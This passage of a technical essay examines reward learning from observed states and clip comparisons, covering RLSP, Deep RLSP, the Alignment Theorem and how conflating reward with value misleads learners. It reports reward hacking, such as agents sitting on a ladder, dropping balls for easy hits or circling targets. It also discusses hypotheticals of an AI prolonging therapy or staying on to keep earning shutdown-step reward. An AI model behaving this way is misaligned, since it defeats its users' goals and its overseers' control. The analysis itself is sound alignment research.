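The finite-horizon assumption can also hide a real preference. Suppose Alice has guests coming tomorrow evening and plans to clean the living room tomorrow afternoon. If she cleaned it today, it would be dusty again by the time they arrived. Cleaning today would make hardly any difference to tomorrow, so she leaves the room dirty.

In the finite-horizon model, deployment is a deadline, so a room that is still dirty when the robot arrives counts as one Alice chose to leave dirty for good. If she had one chance to clean, and the feature "the room is clean" has a single weight with the same prior as before, the calculation is the same as for the boxes but with the sign reversed, and the most probable weight is −0.40. The robot infers from the delay that Alice mildly prefers a dirty room. The evidence for this false conclusion is stronger if she could have cleaned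 at many earlier steps.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working on it lowers her utility by one unit, and finishing brings a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never. Alice cares about the paper but waits until the last possible day. After six days, an algorithm that assumes she is rational apart from random mistakes assigns a very high probability to R being too small to justify the work, which would mean that she doesn't care about finishing. When she finally writes the paper, the algorithm's estimate of R returns to about where it started, because it now treats the whole sequence as noise.

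They also ran an algorithm that allows for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give too much weight to immediate costs, so they plan to work tomorrow and then put it off again when tomorrow comes. This algorithm never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. Both algorithms were given the deadline, so the error in this simulation comes from a wrong model of procrastination and would remain even with the right planning horizon. Both also had data from the ninth day. A robot that arrived on day six and used RLSP would instead see an unwritten paper, and its model would leave out the three days in which Alice could still write it.

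People also postpone things for good reasons, and data on camcorder sales show how badly a model can go wrong when it ignores them. In *Dynamics of Consumer Demand for New Durable Goods*, Gowrisankaran and Rysman (2009) studied the American market for digital camcorders from 2000 to 2006. The average price fell from $930 to $380 while the average number of pixels nearly doubled, so someone who cared about price and quality had good reason to wait. They estimated one model in which shoppers look ahead and may replace their camcorder later, and a static one in which shoppers consider only what is on sale that month.

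In the forward-looking model, buyers were sensitive to price, with a coefficient of −3.30 and a standard error of 1.03. The static model's coefficient was −0.099, with a standard error of 148. That estimate is close to zero, but it is too uncertain to measure how much people care about price. The static model also implied that buyers preferred fewer pixels. Gowrisankaran and Rysman explain that a static model predicts steadily rising sales while prices fall, whereas people who look ahead hold back until prices stop falling. If a model leaves out the reason for waiting, the wait can look like a lack of interest in a lower price. They also mention other causes, such as differences between early and late buyers, and caution that a different static model might have done better.

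Some of their results also come close to the formula r + W. The static coefficients measure a feature's value over the whole time someone owns the camcorder, while the forward-looking ones measure its value per month. At the discount factor they used, the lifetime figure should be about a hundred times the monthly one. For zoom, the static coefficient is 0.608 and the forward-looking one is 0.005, a ratio of roughly 120. Anyone who mistook the static figure for one month's benefit would be including years of future filming in it.

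## When does the assumption do little harm, and what have experiments shown?

Both estimates of how much camcorder buyers value zoom are positive, even though one is about 120 times the other. A camcorder's zoom stays the same for as long as someone owns it, so later months only add more of the benefit the buyer gets in the first. Much of what a robot finds in a house, such as the pictures on the wall and an unbroken vase, will also be the same next week if nobody interferes, so an AI whose model leaves out next week can still correctly infer that Alice wants them.

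### A vase that stays put

Suppose Alice has one chance to break a vase, at time −1, and nothing happens to it afterwards. The robot gives the weight θ_v on an intact vase the same standard normal prior as before, and then finds the vase intact. In the finite-horizon model, Alice gets one step with an intact vase by not breaking it, so she leaves it alone with probability σ(θ_v). The equation is the same as for the moving boxes, so the most probable weight is again 0.40. If Alice counts ten steps, from time 0 to time 9, the probability is σ(10θ_v) and the most probable weight is 0.34. An infinite-horizon Alice with a discount factor of 0.9 also gives 0.34, because the factors 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to ten.

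Robots with these two weights will nearly always do the same thing. Suppose each has ten steps in the room and can avoid the vase by taking a detour. A broken vase would lower the robot's total reward over the ten steps by 4.0 with the finite-horizon weight and by 3.4 with the other weight. The robots behave differently only if the detour would lower total reward by between 3.4 and 4.0.

The robot also learned a weight of 0.40 for the boxes, which led it to obstruct the move. The weight is the same in both cases because the robot has seen Alice make one choice in each. It does more harm with the boxes because they still have to go to another house, while the vase stays where it is.

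In the formula r + W, a feature that lasts for k more steps after deployment has a continuation value of k times its reward, so with plenty of data the finite-horizon model learns a weight k + 1 times too large. The weight still has the right sign, and if everything in the house lasted equally long, the robot would also rank all states correctly. But when durations differ, durable things get too much weight compared with fleeting ones. Suppose Alice gives a weight of 0.3 both to an intact vase, which lasts ten steps, and to a hot pot of tea, which lasts one. The finite-horizon model eventually learns 3 for the vase and 0.3 for the tea. A robot planning ten steps ahead then counts the vase's duration a second time and values it as much as a hundred pots of tea, when Alice would say ten. Few households face that choice, so the likely result is a robot that is too careful with durable objects.

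### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, small maps on which Alice and the robot move one square at a time. In most of them, the robot gets an instruction that leaves out something Alice cares about, and it plans with a weighted sum of the instruction and the inferred reward. Its score is the share of the maximum possible true reward that it earns. The team tuned the weighting for every method. In a separate comparison, they used the instruction as a prior for Alice's weights instead of adding it afterwards, which made little difference.

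"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compares RLSP with three simpler approaches. The first only follows the instruction. The second also penalises every difference from the features observed at deployment. The third, relative reachability, is a published method for avoiding side effects that penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

| | Instruction only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
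|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, full instruction | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, partial instruction | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

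In the toy train world, a train moves around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that avoids all change breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays in place. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, since no preference about it would help explain the observed state.

The apple world has three trees, and the robot gets no instruction. The basket was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. Only RLSP makes the robot continue harvesting. In the battery world, the train stops after ten steps without a new battery, and the supply of batteries is not replenished. Even when the instruction mentions only the purple door, the RLSP robot leaves the door to deliver the last battery.

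RLSP fails with the far-away vase. Alice's route from her starting corner never came near it, so the intact vase is hardly any evidence that she cares about it, and the robot walks through it. If the robot doesn't know where she started and treats every starting state as equally likely, some of the histories it considers take her past the vase, and it goes around. Shah and colleagues point out that, oddly, being less certain about the start can improve the result. A longer planning horizon would not give the robot the missing evidence, because that depends on where Alice walked before the robot arrived.

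These are good results for a first test, but none of the worlds contains anything like a packed box. When the robot arrives, the vases are whole, the harvested apples are in the basket and the train is running. A robot that keeps these things as they are, or produces more of them, will do well whether or not it accounts for Alice's future.

### Carried apples and unwanted batteries

RLSP also learned some odd weights that the scores don't show. In the apple world, it correctly learned a positive weight for apples in the basket, but also a negative weight for apples on trees and a small positive one for carrying an apple. Shah and colleagues call the last two spurious. The robot still harvested correctly, because carrying apples and emptying trees are both part of harvesting.

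The reward for carrying can arise even if Alice finishes the job before deployment, though it resembles the boxes example in that she carries an apple only to get it to the basket. In an invented example, Alice has two steps, and at each step she can do the next part of the job (pick an apple, or put it in the basket) or choose one of four actions that change nothing. The robot finds one apple in the basket and her hands empty, so she must have picked the apple and then put it in. With a standard normal prior on each weight, the most probable weights are 0.90 for the basket and 0.28 for carrying. If Alice acted at random, she would seldom have an apple in her hand, so a reward for carrying helps explain the result.

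More data would correct this error. If Alice stopped at time 0 and cared only about the basket, a robot that saw the results of many such harvests would lower the carrying weight to zero. In contrast, the weight on moving boxes rose from 0.40 to 3.5 when there were more homes to learn from. So the planning horizon may not have produced the carrying weight in the apple world. The horizon would add a separate error if Alice were continuing the harvest and the robot sometimes arrived while she was holding an apple.

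The results for carpets show the same weakness of learning from a single observation. In the room with the vase, RLSP learned a small positive weight for standing on carpets, because most of the pasts that fit the known starting point cross one. When the team let Alice start anywhere, the weight became slightly negative and close to zero. In the battery world, the same change led RLSP to learn a small positive weight for the train losing charge. Some of the pasts now began with the train almost out of charge, and in those Alice had let it stop before she recharged it.

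Alice's dislike of batteries is harder to infer, because putting one in the train also keeps it running, so either preference explains what she did. If Alice has one chance to put the battery in, the finite-horizon model gives a weight of 0.34 to a running train and −0.34 to each spare battery. If she counts ten steps and both effects last that long, the weights are 0.20 and −0.20. These are smaller but still equal in size, so the robot can't determine which of the two she wanted just by assuming a longer planning horizon. A longer horizon could help if the robot also allowed for Alice's later use of the last battery.

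Better evidence could separate the two preferences more directly. A similar problem arises when someone corrects a robot's movement, because many features change together. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, address this by holding the movement fixed and letting the person rearrange the scene, so only the moved object can explain the edit. Their robot learned preferences from these edits that it could not learn from corrections to its movement. If Alice took a spare battery away without touching the train, a robot could likewise learn something about batteries alone.

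### What the test of T measures

In one of the 2019 experiments, Shah and colleagues gave RLSP the wrong value of T and measured how much true reward the robot earned. The experiment seems at first to test the planning horizon, because they call T Alice's planning horizon. They let Alice start in any state, because a known starting state was often incompatible with the observed state under the wrong T.

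When the assumed horizon T was too small, the robot generally did worse, because one or two actions by Alice could have served many goals. When T was too large, the robot still learned what to avoid, since a vase that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence that Alice took care not to break it. But the robot got worse at picking apples, because an Alice who wanted apples would have picked more than two in 100 steps. In the battery world, the state of the train implies that Alice inserted the battery two steps before the robot was deployed. If she had 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to insert it, and hardly any reward function explains that delay.

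All these explanations are about how long Alice had been at work, and the calculation ended at time 0 in every run. The experiment therefore tested the lookback window. To test planning beyond deployment, the team would have had to keep the window fixed and vary how many later steps Alice considers.

For the same reason, Shah and colleagues' conclusion that RLSP does no harm when T is badly wrong may not carry over. Their robot's performance fell only to the level it would have reached by following the instruction alone. But a robot that blocks the moving van does worse than one that learned nothing from the room.

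### Runners in mid-stride

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues extended the method beyond gridworlds with Deep RLSP, which uses neural networks to learn its features and its model of the past. They tested it in a physics simulator with a pole to balance, a two-legged runner called the cheetah and a one-legged hopper. For each task, they first trained an agent on the true reward, then drew 1, 10 or 50 states from recordings of that agent and gave Deep RLSP only those states.

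A state drawn from such a recording usually shows the cheetah in the middle of a run, so the assumption that the run ends there is false. Deep RLSP's simulated agent does not track the time left until deployment, but the feature totals still include nothing after the observed state.

They also tried a much simpler method, AverageFeatures, which doesn't simulate the past. It uses the features of the observed state, averaged if there are several states, as the reward weights. The robot then tries to have as much as possible of whatever the observed state contained. The table gives the average reward over three runs, with the original agent's reward for comparison.

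| | Original agent | Deep RLSP, 1 state | AverageFeatures, 1 state | Deep RLSP, 50 states | AverageFeatures, 50 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 339 | 6 |
| Run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | 6,078 | 4,504 |
| Run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | 7,588 | 11,616 |
| Hop, where a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 72 | 65 |
| Hop, where a fall costs reward | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 1,667 | 2,078 |

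After seeing a single state of an agent running backwards, AverageFeatures earned 93% of that agent's reward and Deep RLSP earned 43%. For running forwards, the results vary too much between runs to show which method is better. A single state can be enough partly because the simulator's states include velocities, which Lindner and colleagues acknowledge makes the task easier than it sounds. A runner at full speed is also like the vase, because it will still be running a moment later, so its present and future states are evidence of the same preference.

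This explanation fits the pole less well, because an upright pole is also something to keep as it is. AverageFeatures scored at most 6 out of 1,000 on it. A likely reason is that its reward keeps rising with the observed features, which suits a runner, for which more speed is better, but not a pole that has to stay in the middle. Deep RLSP's score of 303 is not much of a success either, since its standard error is 299, about what one good run and two failures would produce. Lindner and colleagues had also added recordings of an expert balancing the pole to the data for learning features, since an agent acting at random drops it almost at once.

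Before the physics tasks, both methods were tested on the five gridworlds with the hand-written features. Deep RLSP behaved just as RLSP had, but AverageFeatures failed in several of them. In the battery world, it inferred that Alice didn't want the remaining battery used up, the same mistake as the robot that won't open a tin of tomatoes. In the apple world, the robot harvested apples but avoided the furthest tree, because AverageFeatures also rewarded it for staying where it had started. In the room with the vase, AverageFeatures failed because the feature counts broken vases. There were none, so the feature's weight was zero.

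The battery result shows the difference between treating the observed state as Alice's goal, as AverageFeatures does, and treating it as the last state she cares about, as RLSP does. RLSP also simulates how she reached that state, so it can tell that she used a battery on purpose. Simulating the past protects the robot from some of the mistakes that come from taking a snapshot as a goal, but not when the reason for what Alice did lies after deployment.

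Another experiment used two skills that a different algorithm had discovered for the cheetah, balancing on its front leg and making big leaps. Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well from one state. From one state of the leap, it learned only an erratic hop, and it needed 50 states to match the original relatively closely. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the balancing state shows the cheetah was trying to balance because its low velocities rule out a flip, whereas one moment in mid-air doesn't determine what the jump looked like. This fits the difference between a state someone maintains and one they are passing through. But the evidence is thin because the team judged the skills mostly by watching videos, and their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

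Even when balancing, the copy sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. Lindner and colleagues suspect that simulating at most ten steps of the past makes behaviour unstable over longer periods. Results were worse at 30 steps, but they don't show how well a longer window would work with an accurate model of the past.

These results also shouldn't be taken as support for the finite horizon because the agent whose preferences Deep RLSP inferred had the same body and task as the robot that used them. A robot that only has to copy someone can often succeed with a reward that mixes means and ends, as long as it leads to similar behaviour. But Alice's household robot has to act alongside her and do different things. When Lindner and colleagues trained new agents more thoroughly on the rewards learned from the two skills, those agents performed significantly worse than the policies Deep RLSP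 had learned while inferring the rewards. They attribute the gap to the limited amount of policy training that was practical inside the algorithm, and it is unclear from the experiment whether the horizon contributed.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments compares what the robot learns from the same observed states when it models Alice as having a finite horizon and when it models her as continuing to plan. No later experiment appears to do so either, as of late 2026. Shah's dissertation still describes the robot as observing the final state of a person who has been acting for some time.

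The nearest work is a cognitive science paper, *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which models how people interpret a snapshot of someone partway through a task. The model accounts for possible routes into the observed state and onward to a goal, and assumes the snapshot was equally likely to catch the person at any point along the way. The researchers recruited 200 people for each of three kinds of puzzle and found that the model's answers correlated strongly with the participants' answers.

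Two of the puzzles show someone partway through a task. In one, a figure on an eight-by-eight map needs keys to open the doors between it and a gem. When people see it next to the green key, they infer that it is going for the key because it wants the blue gem behind the door. In the other, a fire alarm interrupts someone spelling a word with six lettered blocks, and people have to guess the word and which blocks the person touched. An observer who assumed that the task had ended by the time of the snapshot would have trouble with both, since they would have to conclude that the key and the half-built word were the goals.

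Chandra and colleagues list RLSP's end-of-journey assumption among the things they improve on, and they call RLSP highly sensitive to T, whereas Shah and colleagues had found it reasonably robust. They may disagree partly about what to measure, since a robot can behave well with quite inaccurate weights, as the one in the apple world did. The 2023 experiments can't settle the matter because they don't run RLSP on the puzzles, only the slower sampling method of Lopez-Brau and colleagues, which also lets the person continue past the trace. The experiments also give a positive reward only to the final goal, so the model could never conclude that someone wanted a key for its own sake, whereas a robot in a house full of boxes doesn't know in advance which things people want for their own sake.

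Other recent work is less closely related. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot adds objects to a partly arranged room to match the owner's habits, using the current scene and, where available, earlier ones. The method uses the existing arrangement as a guide to where objects belong, without accounting for whether the owner had finished.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examines the more general question of how wrong the inferred reward becomes when the model of the person is slightly wrong. According to its theoretical analysis, the error can be arbitrarily large in the worst case but should be small on average under some assumptions. The experiments use map navigation and a spacecraft-landing game, with simulated biases, a simulated learner and data from real people. The algorithm in these experiments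 can learn from the demonstrator's many choices, while RLSP has only the state the person left behind.

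## Does the same error arise when people compare short clips, and how much damage can it do?

An AI can also learn what someone wants by showing them pairs of short clips and asking which they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to teach the simulated hopper to do backflips, with 900 comparisons of one- to two-second clips and less than an hour of training. A neural network learned a reward function that explained the answers, and the hopper learned to maximize that reward. Van Roy writes in his lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), that people's choices have played an important role in learning the reward functions that guide modern AI products.

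A clip often ends in the middle of an activity, just as a room that Alice has packed up shows a move in progress. The usual method assumes that Alice judges each clip only by the reward inside it, which leaves out whatever would happen next, just as RLSP leaves out the time after deployment. But people often judge a clip by where it is heading. For example, someone who cares only about winning will judge a two-second clip of a chess game by the position on the board when it stops.

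### Three ways to score a clip

Suppose Alice compares clips A and B. The methods discussed here all model the probability that she prefers A as σ(score of A − score of B), the same logistic rule as for packing, but they differ in how they score each clip.

| Score | Formula | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) | The reward inside the clip |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) − V\*(sₜ)] | How far each action falls short of the best one |
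| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) | The reward inside the clip, plus the value of the state where it ends |

The sums run over the steps of the clip, and s_T is its last state. Here the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. Q\* is the value of taking an action and then acting as well as possible, and V\* is the value of acting as well as possible from the start. V in the last row is the value Alice believes a state has, which may be wrong.

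The usual method compares clips by their partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, proposes comparing them by regret, which is the cumulative advantage with its sign reversed. A clip with only perfect decisions has zero regret, and every mistake adds to it. In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before any impact, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The partial return favours the first clip because only the second contains any damage, whereas regret favours the second, as most people probably would.

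*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes the bootstrapped return and illustrates it with a robot looking for treasure. In the following version, which uses invented numbers, the robot is in the second cell of a row of seven, the treasure is in the seventh, and each step reduces the reward by one unit. Clip A shows one step to the left and clip B shows two steps to the right. Alice may believe that the left end is a dead end, or that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right, in the cell with the treasure.

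| | Clip A | Clip B | Alice's likelier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | A, 73% |
| Bootstrapped return, dead end | −7 | −5 | B, 88% |
| Bootstrapped return, row wraps around | −2 | −5 | A, 95% |
| Cumulative advantage, dead end | −2 | 0 | B, 88% |
| Cumulative advantage, row wraps around | 0 | −3 | A, 95% |

Partial return predicts that Alice will prefer A because it is shorter, whatever she believes about the row. The other two scores take her beliefs into account and predict the same choices as each other here. They agree whenever both clips start in the same state and the outcome of every action is certain.

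Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to behaviour that better fitted people's interests. This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward inside a clip, but weaker evidence that they judge by regret rather than bootstrapped return, since the two often predict the same preference.

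Cumulative advantage and the bootstrapped return can still lead an AI to different conclusions. Suppose Alice wrongly believes that the row wraps around, so she prefers A. An AI that explains her choice by cumulative advantage, and knows that the left end is a dead end, must conclude that she wants something on the left. An AI that uses the bootstrapped return can learn both r and V from her choices, so it can attribute her mistake to V rather than r.

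### What the Alignment Theorem assumes

Marklund and Van Roy's formal argument for the bootstrapped return, the Alignment Theorem, relies on two assumptions. First, a reward function describes Alice's preferences between whole futures, including gambles between them. Second, she judges a clip by imagining what would happen after it ends. Her picture of the future can be wrong, but it must be the same for every clip. The effects of a clip must also fade in this picture, so that the long-run frequency of each state doesn't depend on where the clip ended.

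Under these assumptions, some pair of functions r and V reproduces all her choices between clips. In any such pair, r ranks whole futures exactly as she does. An AI that fits both functions to enough of her choices can therefore learn what she wants for its own sake, even if she is wrong about how to get it.

The requirement that effects fade is restrictive. If Alice expects an intact vase to stay intact forever, a clip in which it breaks changes her expectations of the future permanently. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding fictitious states can accommodate some preferences that violate the second assumption, but they don't show that this works for all of them.

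They also tested the idea in a simulation. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid, and one of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. From comparisons of three-state clips, the AI recovered the same reward function for both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where the goal is worth 1 and the least valued state 0. The AI learned more slowly when the simulated person cared more about what came after the clip. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V then cancels out. The simulated people chose exactly as the AI assumed, so the experiment tests the learning method, not whether real people choose this way.

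Marklund and Van Roy also analyze what happens when the AI assumes the wrong score. The table shows whether the AI learns a reward that fits Alice's preferences, given unlimited data.

| Alice judges by | AI assumes partial return | AI assumes cumulative advantage | AI assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Cumulative advantage | only if her beliefs are right | only if her beliefs are right | only if her beliefs are right |
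| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

The bootstrapped return is the safest assumption because it includes the partial return as a special case. If Alice ignores the future, the AI can learn that V is zero everywhere.

### How value becomes reward

The "no" in the bottom left corner of the table is the case that resembles RLSP, because Alice looks ahead and the AI assumes that she doesn't. Marklund and colleagues analyse it for reward functions that score only states, as RLSP's do. Take two clips that start in the same state and last one step, one ending in state x and the other in state y. The reward of the starting state counts equally in both scores and cancels, so Alice prefers the first clip with probability

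σ(V(x) − V(y)).

The usual method tries to explain the same choice with a learned reward r̂ and predicts

σ(r̂(x) − r̂(y)).

The two probabilities are equal if r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V(x) − V(y), so the usual method learns value instead of reward, much as RLSP learns r + W.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons that link all the states and a reward function that can assign any number to any state. Real comparisons are messier, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, where the two clips almost never started in the same state and each contained many steps. Marklund and colleagues expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value, so they also ask how much harm such a mixture can do.

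### The agent at the top of the ladder

Their main example from a real experiment is an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. The agent climbs to the top rung and stays there indefinitely. The ladder is useful only for reaching the key, but the agent keeps earning learned reward for standing on it.

The agent comes from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games without showing them the score, using recordings of an expert player and up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In another experiment, they froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and two other games, the new agent did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning.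 The predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed.

This probably came from a program's comparisons of clips, although it looks like a person's foresight turning into reward. In most of the experiments, a program rather than a person compared the clips, and it chose whichever had the higher game score. The frozen models apparently came from such runs, because the team chose the best of several runs for each game and had only one run with human answers. A program that compares only the scores within clips can't give a ladder credit for a key that comes later.

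A better explanation is that the reward is badly timed. Each answer covers a whole 25-step clip, so it doesn't show which step earned the points. If clips in which the agent gets the key also tend to show the agent at the top of the ladder, the network may assign some of the reward to being there. Ibarz and colleagues say that agents can exploit imprecisely timed rewards. An entry on this game in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of cases in which AI systems exploit flaws in their objectives, also describes the model as giving the reward too early, for an action that only seems to lead to the key. The entry is credited to Jan Leike, one of the team.

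Van Roy's lecture notes present the ladder as a result of human choices and attribute the experiment to Christiano and colleagues, but *Montezuma's Revenge* was not among the games in Christiano and colleagues' paper. A similar doubt applies to the evidence from that paper's simulated robots. With 1,400 comparisons, which a program had answered, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward also favoured behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Marklund and Van Roy take the results on these robots as a sign that people judge clips by what they expect to follow.

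The human answers that Ibarz and colleagues collected are better evidence. The team told its contractors to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but in *Pong* and *Breakout* they still prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. Hitting the ball is a means of scoring, but the learned reward treated it as an end in itself, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the contractors marked down clips in which the agent died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which it seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but the agent got stuck in repetitive behaviour rather than exploring more.

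Agents trained on human answers did clearly worse than those trained on simulated answers in these three games, but not in most of the others. Part of the gap in *Montezuma's Revenge* comes from ordinary mistakes, since between 5% and 10% of the human answers were wrong by the game's score. Having only one run per game makes it hard to tell how much of the damage came from treating means as ends.

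### A hundred days of waiting

Marklund and colleagues show how bad the damage can get with a three-state example. The story here is invented, but the structure is theirs. An AI runs Alice's household, and each step is a day. Ordinary days have a reward of 0. On an ordinary day, the AI can try to arrange a day trip, and it succeeds with probability ε. If it does, the next day is a packing day, which Alice dislikes, with a reward of −1. On a packing day, the AI can either go ahead with the trip the next day, which has a large reward M and is followed by an ordinary day, or stay, which makes the next day another packing day.

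Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. If the AI always moves things along, a full cycle contains on average 100 ordinary days, one packing day and one trip. The total reward is 19 over 102 days, or about 0.19 a day, which is the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1, which Alice gets if every day is a packing day.

Now suppose that the AI has learned the right reward for ordinary days and trips, but a reward of p for packing. If it keeps packing, it earns p a day. If it moves on, it earns (p + 20)/102. Packing forever is better by the learned reward if

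p > 20/101 ≈ 0.198.

A learned reward of about 0.2 for packing, 1% of the reward for the trip, is therefore enough to make the AI pack every day, which lowers Alice's average true reward from 0.19 to −1. The true reward for packing is −1, so the AI's estimate has to be off by about 1.2. That is 6% of the reward for the trip, which is still a small error for such a bad result.

The effect of mixing in some value is similar. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation β by

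r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV,

where shifting r̂ or multiplying it by a positive number makes no difference. Relative to an ordinary day, a packing day has a value of about 18.6 and a trip about 19.8. The two are close because a packing day is only one step away from a trip. With these numbers the AI gets stuck when β exceeds about 0.06, so a reward function that is 94% correct in this sense can produce the worst possible behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. If the AI has learned pure value, it gets stuck whenever M is greater than about 1.01.

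According to Marklund and colleagues, two conditions make an environment so sensitive:

- Some states have a high reward, but the AI can't visit them often.
- Some other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the AI can visit them often.

If the AI could arrange a trip with probability 0.5, a cycle would last only four days on average. The first condition for getting stuck would then hold only if the learned reward for packing exceeded 6.7 or β exceeded 0.63. The second condition fails if Alice's luggage has to leave the house the next morning, because the AI then can't repeat the packing day.

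Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI therapist could meet both conditions. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as checking a lock, first for perhaps a minute, then for longer. If the AI's learned reward counts each short period of resistance as a success, it might repeat the one-minute exercise forever, because a cured patient would stop coming and the reward would end. In another of their examples, the operators want the AI to shut down. If the AI earns reward for each step towards shutting down, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

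These cases are hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward learned from real data is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The result shows that a small error can be enough, but not how often real environments have the two properties.

### Do rewards for useful steps merely speed up learning?

Programmers often reward useful steps on purpose, because an AI learns slowly if all the reward comes at the end. People who compare clips may do the same without meaning to. In the driving game *Enduro*, Christiano and colleagues' learning algorithm rarely overtook other cars by trying things at random. Their human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score. Training on human answers also worked better than training on simulated ones for a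 four-legged robot, apparently because the judges had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright. One might therefore expect an AI that treats means as ends to reach the same goals sooner.

That is true in some environments, but not in the packing example. The AI there has finished learning and found the best possible behaviour for its reward function, so learning speed plays no part. Marklund and colleagues also recall an agent in a boat race that got reward for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the lap. Another agent, learning to ride a bicycle, got reward for moving closer to a goal and learned to circle it.

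A reward for a useful step is harmful if the AI can collect it repeatedly without getting any further. Using cumulative advantage as the reward avoids this problem. In the packing example, the AI would get 0 for moving on from a packing day and about −1.19 for staying, so it would move on. Marklund and Van Roy prove that using advantage as the reward preserves Alice's ranking of policies when her beliefs about the environment are right. Potential-based shaping is safe for a similar reason, since it adds reward when the AI moves to a higher-value state and subtracts it when the AI returns.

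An AI that scores only states cannot use this solution, because it can't reward the decision to leave with a packed suitcase separately from the packed suitcase itself. If Alice compares one-step clips from the same state, she makes the same choices whether she judges them by cumulative advantage or by bootstrapped return, and an AI with a state-only reward still learns value. The encouraging results for advantage in the table of learners rely on a reward that can depend on actions. Ibarz and colleagues left actions out of their reward model because including them didn't improve performance, although the model took four video frames as input and could detect some movement from them. RLSP's reward, θ·f(s), depends only on the state.

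Using the advantage as a reward is also less safe in practice than in theory. Marklund and colleagues report that agents did poorly in later experiments by Knox and others when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

### A robot that prefers things as they are

Shah responded to worries about an AI exploiting RLSP's reward by saying that nobody should use it as the robot's whole objective. When the paper came out in 2019, Shah wrote that the aim was to prevent some bad outcomes and learn more about people's preferences without asking them for more work. One reason was that a robot can't do better than Alice unless it has a good model of her mistakes, so a robot without one should mostly leave things alone.

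This status quo bias favours keeping the living room as it is, so the robot has little reason to seek out an extreme arrangement that happens to score well. Shah speculated that the bias might make RLSP's reward safer to maximise than one learned by recording many people's behaviour over a long time. Shah still expected the recordings to give better results overall, because small errors in the robot's dynamics, features or list of actions lead to large errors in what RLSP infers.

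The protection the bias gives depends on the day the robot arrives. In the packing example, a robot that arrives on an ordinary day and keeps everything as it is gives Alice an average of 0 instead of 0.19. She misses her trips, but nothing gets worse. If the robot arrives on a packing day, the bias causes the damage, because keeping everything as it is gives her −1, the same result as the most harmful policy.

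Adding the reward from Alice's instructions may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose she has told the robot about the trips, so the instructions give a trip a reward of 20 and everything else 0. The robot also gives packing a weight of 0.40λ. The 0.40 is what RLSP inferred from a single observation of the moving boxes, and λ sets how much the inferred reward counts. The robot gets stuck if 0.40λ is greater than 0.198, or λ is about 0.5 or more. In the 2019 experiments, the team tuned λ in worlds where the observed state was worth keeping, so the tuned value is of little use for choosing λ in a house full of boxes.

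The Atari experiments suggest that continued feedback during training is another safeguard. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of the reward only when the reward model was frozen. When people or the simulated judge kept comparing new clips, they could rate the bad behaviour lower once it became common. RLSP learns from one observation at deployment, so its reward is frozen from the start unless the robot gets further evidence. To correct the reward, Alice would have to notice that the packing was going on too long, and the robot would have to learn from her reaction.

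### What changes when the evidence is a room

Alice's last choice before deployment has the same form as a comparison of two one-step clips. She can either bring about a state in which the boxes are packed or leave things as they are. She chooses according to the value of the resulting states, but an AI that leaves out the future attributes her choice to their reward.

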